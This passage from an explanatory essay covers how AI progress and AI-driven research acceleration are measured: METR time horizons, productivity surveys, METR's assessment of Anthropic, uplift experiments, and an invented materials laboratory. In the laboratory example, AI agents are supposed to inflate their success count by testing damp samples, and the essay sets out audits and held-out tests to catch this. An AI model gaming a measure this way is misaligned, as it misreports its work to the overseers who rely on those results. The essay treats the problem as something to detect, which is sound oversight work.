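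We know this only because METR tested 14 models on both sets. If it had used the new tasks only for new models, nobody could have separated the change in the test from the change in AI. METR also ran the old tasks on its new testing software, which made little difference. Anyone who replaces a measure should use both versions on the same work for a while, because this may be impossible later. METR, for example, could not retest some older models because their developers had withdrawn them.

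### Equal steps that are not equal

Even with a fixed set of tasks, equal increases in a score may not represent equal progress. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) instead estimates this relationship from METR's results for 26 models, and finds that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

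Their curve was also more accurate than METR's formula at predicting results on tasks it had not been fitted to. But when they estimated each model's general ability without converting it into minutes, the estimates followed METR's published chart almost exactly. The chart may therefore be a good guide to how ability has grown on these tasks, even if some of the times on it are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship could change again for longer tasks, so a future tenfold increase could mean more or less than a past one.

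### How robust is the trend?

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still growing exponentially, and METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Because the tasks changed again, any increase since the earlier estimates may partly reflect the new tasks.

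Uncertainty about the human times affects the horizons much more than the trend. METR treats each human time as exact, although it may rest on a few successful attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

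The trend is more reliable because an error that changes every task's time by the same factor doesn't affect it. If every human time is half what it should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend. For example, if METR gave its longest tasks to its fastest people, the times for those tasks are too short and recent progress has been faster than it looks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

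Mistakes in the analysis can also affect some models more than others. In March 2026, METR (2026) described correcting a modelling error that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered some of these horizons by 20%, while older models' horizons changed less. Predictions are even less certain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four reasonable statistical models fit the past data about equally well but give very different predictions.

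Time horizons would also miss some changes in the pace of research. They measure what a model can do alone on tasks with clear answers, and models did worse on METR's judged tasks. A longer horizon doesn't show that researchers are finishing projects sooner, or that the projects are worth doing.

### When activity grows faster than results

A more direct approach is to count what researchers produce, but AI can increase some kinds of output much more than others. Kwa (2026) discusses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean eight times as much research. If coding takes up a share s of a project and becomes k times faster, while everything else stays the same, then

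overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding becomes 8 times as fast (k = 8), the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast if coding was half of the work, and 3.3 times as fast if it was 80%. Kwa, a METR researcher, concludes from several economic models that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic. His conclusion assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old code. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, lines of code are a poor measure of output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

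Surveys can estimate how much AI helps people without counting code, but the results depend on the question. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found a median reported speed-up of 3 times, but a median reported increase in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR suspects that even these answers are too high. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) also judged that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

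Speed-ups can differ from gains in value because people use AI to do things they would otherwise have skipped. METR distinguishes speed-ups on old tasks, speed-ups on new tasks, and gains in value. Suppose a researcher used to make two charts by hand for each paper and now has AI make twenty. Making all twenty by hand might have taken a week, so AI appears to save her a lot of time. But she would never have made most of them without AI, and the paper may be only slightly better.

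Saving time at one stage of research can also move the bottleneck to a later stage. If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and AI raises the number it proposes from 12 to 30, the laboratory still tests only ten, and its backlog grows by 20 a month instead of two. Scientists with more hypotheses to choose from may test better ones, but measuring the hours AI saves on proposing hypotheses can't show whether the ones they test are better.

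### Research acceleration at Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure the pace of research inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, from August to October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said that 1.3 times or 3 times would not surprise them.

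The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Reasonable changes to the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The 95% interval leaves out this important source of uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty within one analysis.

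When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also points out that the acceleration is much harder to see without Anthropic's unreleased models, so an outsider with only public data could reasonably have missed it.

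Faster growth in an index is also evidence of faster progress only if its points keep roughly the same meaning. As with time horizons, the size of each step depends on the formula that turns test results into a score. Because the index mostly reflects tasks with clear answers, it wouldn't show a slowdown in choosing good research questions, or an improvement in safety research that no benchmark covers.

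The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help. But METR can't observe how fast Anthropic would have worked without that help, so the 80% is a judgement. Other factors probably had a larger role in late 2025.

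Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's published assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that material had been redacted, and describe which findings depended on it.

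These redactions make the estimate harder for anyone else to check, though they don't make it wrong. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can examine the index and its wide range of results, but they can't judge whether the hidden evidence justifies METR's conclusion, so they have to rely on METR's judgement. METR relied on Anthropic for access. It took no payment, but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

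The precise figure matters because companies make commitments that depend on it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. Given this uncertainty, "about 2" would have been a fairer description.

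METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold for an uncertain quantity needs a rule for what to do when the estimate is close to it, because a company that acts only once it is sure its models have crossed the threshold will usually act late.

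### One task and two models

An experiment in which researchers do some tasks with AI and some without can give clearer evidence about cause. METR did this with experienced software developers in early 2025 and found that AI made them about 20% slower. It started a larger study that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why METR no longer trusts the results. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the study would underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably measure the time of developers who ran several agents at once.

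METR's next design, used in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave every participant AI, randomly assigning them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours of active working time to make the same program, a script for fine-tuning a model, run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up factor of about 1.8.

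Random assignment makes it less likely that better researchers got the better model. Because the task was fixed, participants could not switch to work that AI makes easy. Measuring the result in hours also avoids the problem with scales, since nobody has to decide how much a given reduction in running time is worth.

But the 1.8 compares one model with another, not with working without AI. METR could compare each new model with the one before and multiply the results, but any errors would multiply too. If three successive speed-ups were each measured as 1.8 but were really 1.5, the total would come out as 5.8 instead of 3.4. The pilot also covers only one task, with an automatic score and a goal that METR had already chosen, so it would miss any effect on how researchers choose projects. It counted only active human time, so it would also miss delays while people wait for experiments. The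 task will eventually become too easy, once everyone can make the script run about as fast as possible.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) argues that no single measure is enough to track how far AI has automated its own development. It proposes a set of measures, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI mistakes escape human review. Some of these measures are more informative together. For example, a company's growing use of AI for high-stakes decisions is more worrying if the number of defects in the AI's work is also rising.

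### A plan for a materials laboratory

An invented laboratory can show how several measures work together. It is looking for solid materials that could replace the flammable liquid in batteries. Last year its chemists reported 20 successes, and an outside laboratory remade all 20 and confirmed 16. This year AI agents will choose the recipes, operate the robots that make the materials, and report which ones work. In January, before the agents start, the director writes this plan:

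| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Goal | Battery makers get solid materials that they can use instead of the liquid |
| Visible measure | Number of new materials that conduct lithium ions above a set level on the laboratory's own instruments |
| Held-out measure | Number that still pass when someone else makes them from the recipe and tests them on different instruments |
| Judged sample | Three battery experts score ten materials for originality and ease of manufacture, without knowing whether people or agents found them |
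| Late outcome | Number that a battery maker is still developing three years later |
| Auditor | An outside laboratory that chooses the retests at random and gets a fixed fee from the funder |

Each measure covers something the others miss. If moisture makes a material seem to conduct better, agents could raise the visible count by testing damp samples. An outside laboratory would catch this when it made fresh, dry samples and could not reproduce the result. The outside laboratory would accept fifteen slight variations on one known material if they all worked, but the experts would object. Neither the outside laboratory nor the experts can be sure that a factory could make a material cheaply, so the late outcome is also needed.

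The funder pays the auditor so that the laboratory can't reward lenient results. The agents never see the result for any particular material, because a held-out test becomes less informative as agents learn from it.

The director also decides in January what to do about a gap. The auditor will retest ten of the reported successes:

1. If it confirms eight or more, the laboratory continues as before.
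2. If it confirms five to seven, it retests another ten. If it then confirms 13 or fewer of the 20, the laboratory looks for the cause and fixes it before expanding the agents' work.
3. If it confirms four or fewer, the laboratory pauses the agents immediately and has someone read their logs.

At the end of the year, the agents report 40 successes. The auditor retests 10 and confirms 6. The estimate for the whole set is therefore

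40 × 6/10 = 24

with a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 33. The visible count has risen by 20 since last year, from 20 to 40, while the estimated held-out count has risen by 8, from 16 to 24. The gap is 12, but the interval means that it could be anywhere from about 3 to 23.

This interval is too wide to show whether the agents found more real materials than last year's 16, or whether they are less reliable than the chemists. They may have found fewer than 16, or they may have found 32, twice as many. Finding 32 out of 40 would also match the chemists' confirmation rate of 80% last year.

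That is why the rule requires more retests before anyone changes the agents. If 32 of the 40 were real, ten random retests would confirm seven or fewer about 31% of the time. The same agents would trigger the immediate pause only about once in 800 audits. If only half of the 40 were real, there would be about a 3% chance of eight or more confirmations, which would let the laboratory continue as before.

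Suppose that each retest costs $5,000. If the auditor kept confirming 60% of the materials, a larger audit would give these results:

| Retests | Confirmed | Estimated real successes | Rough 95% interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 24 | 13 to 33 | $50,000 |
| 20 | 12 | 24 | 17 to 30 | $100,000 |
| 30 | 18 | 24 | 20 to 27 | $150,000 |
| 40 | 24 | 24 | No sampling error | $200,000 |

The second $50,000 is worth spending because it lets the director answer both questions. An interval of 17 to 30 real materials is above last year's 16 and below the 32 needed to match the chemists' reliability. The agents have probably found more real materials, but a larger share of their reported successes are false. Another $50,000 would make the estimate more precise without changing what the director should do.

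Suppose the auditor confirms 12 of 20. The director reports an estimate of 24 successes to the funder, along with the interval, and, as the rule requires, looks for the cause of the eight failures. The agents' logs show that six of the samples were damp. The laboratory adds an automatic drying step but doesn't tell the agents which materials failed. Next year the auditor uses the same retest, so the results remain comparable, and adds a new test in case the agents have found another shortcut.

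The experts find a different problem. Four of their ten materials are minor variations on the same compound. The laboratory decides to count families of materials instead of individual materials. For the first year it reports both counts, and it recounts last year's 20 successes by family. Otherwise the agents' output would seem to fall just because the laboratory had started counting differently.

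The comparison with last year still can't show that the agents caused the improvement, since the laboratory may also have bought better robots. Next year the director could list promising types of material and assign each one at random to the chemists or the agents, with the same budget for both. That would be a fairer test, though it would take some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

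Suppose that three years later, battery makers are still developing three of the chemists' materials and two of the agents'. Those numbers are too small to show which group did better. But if the agents' materials keep doing worse in later years, even after passing the retests, the director should check whether the laboratory is selecting for the wrong property, since a material can conduct well and still be too brittle to survive in a battery.
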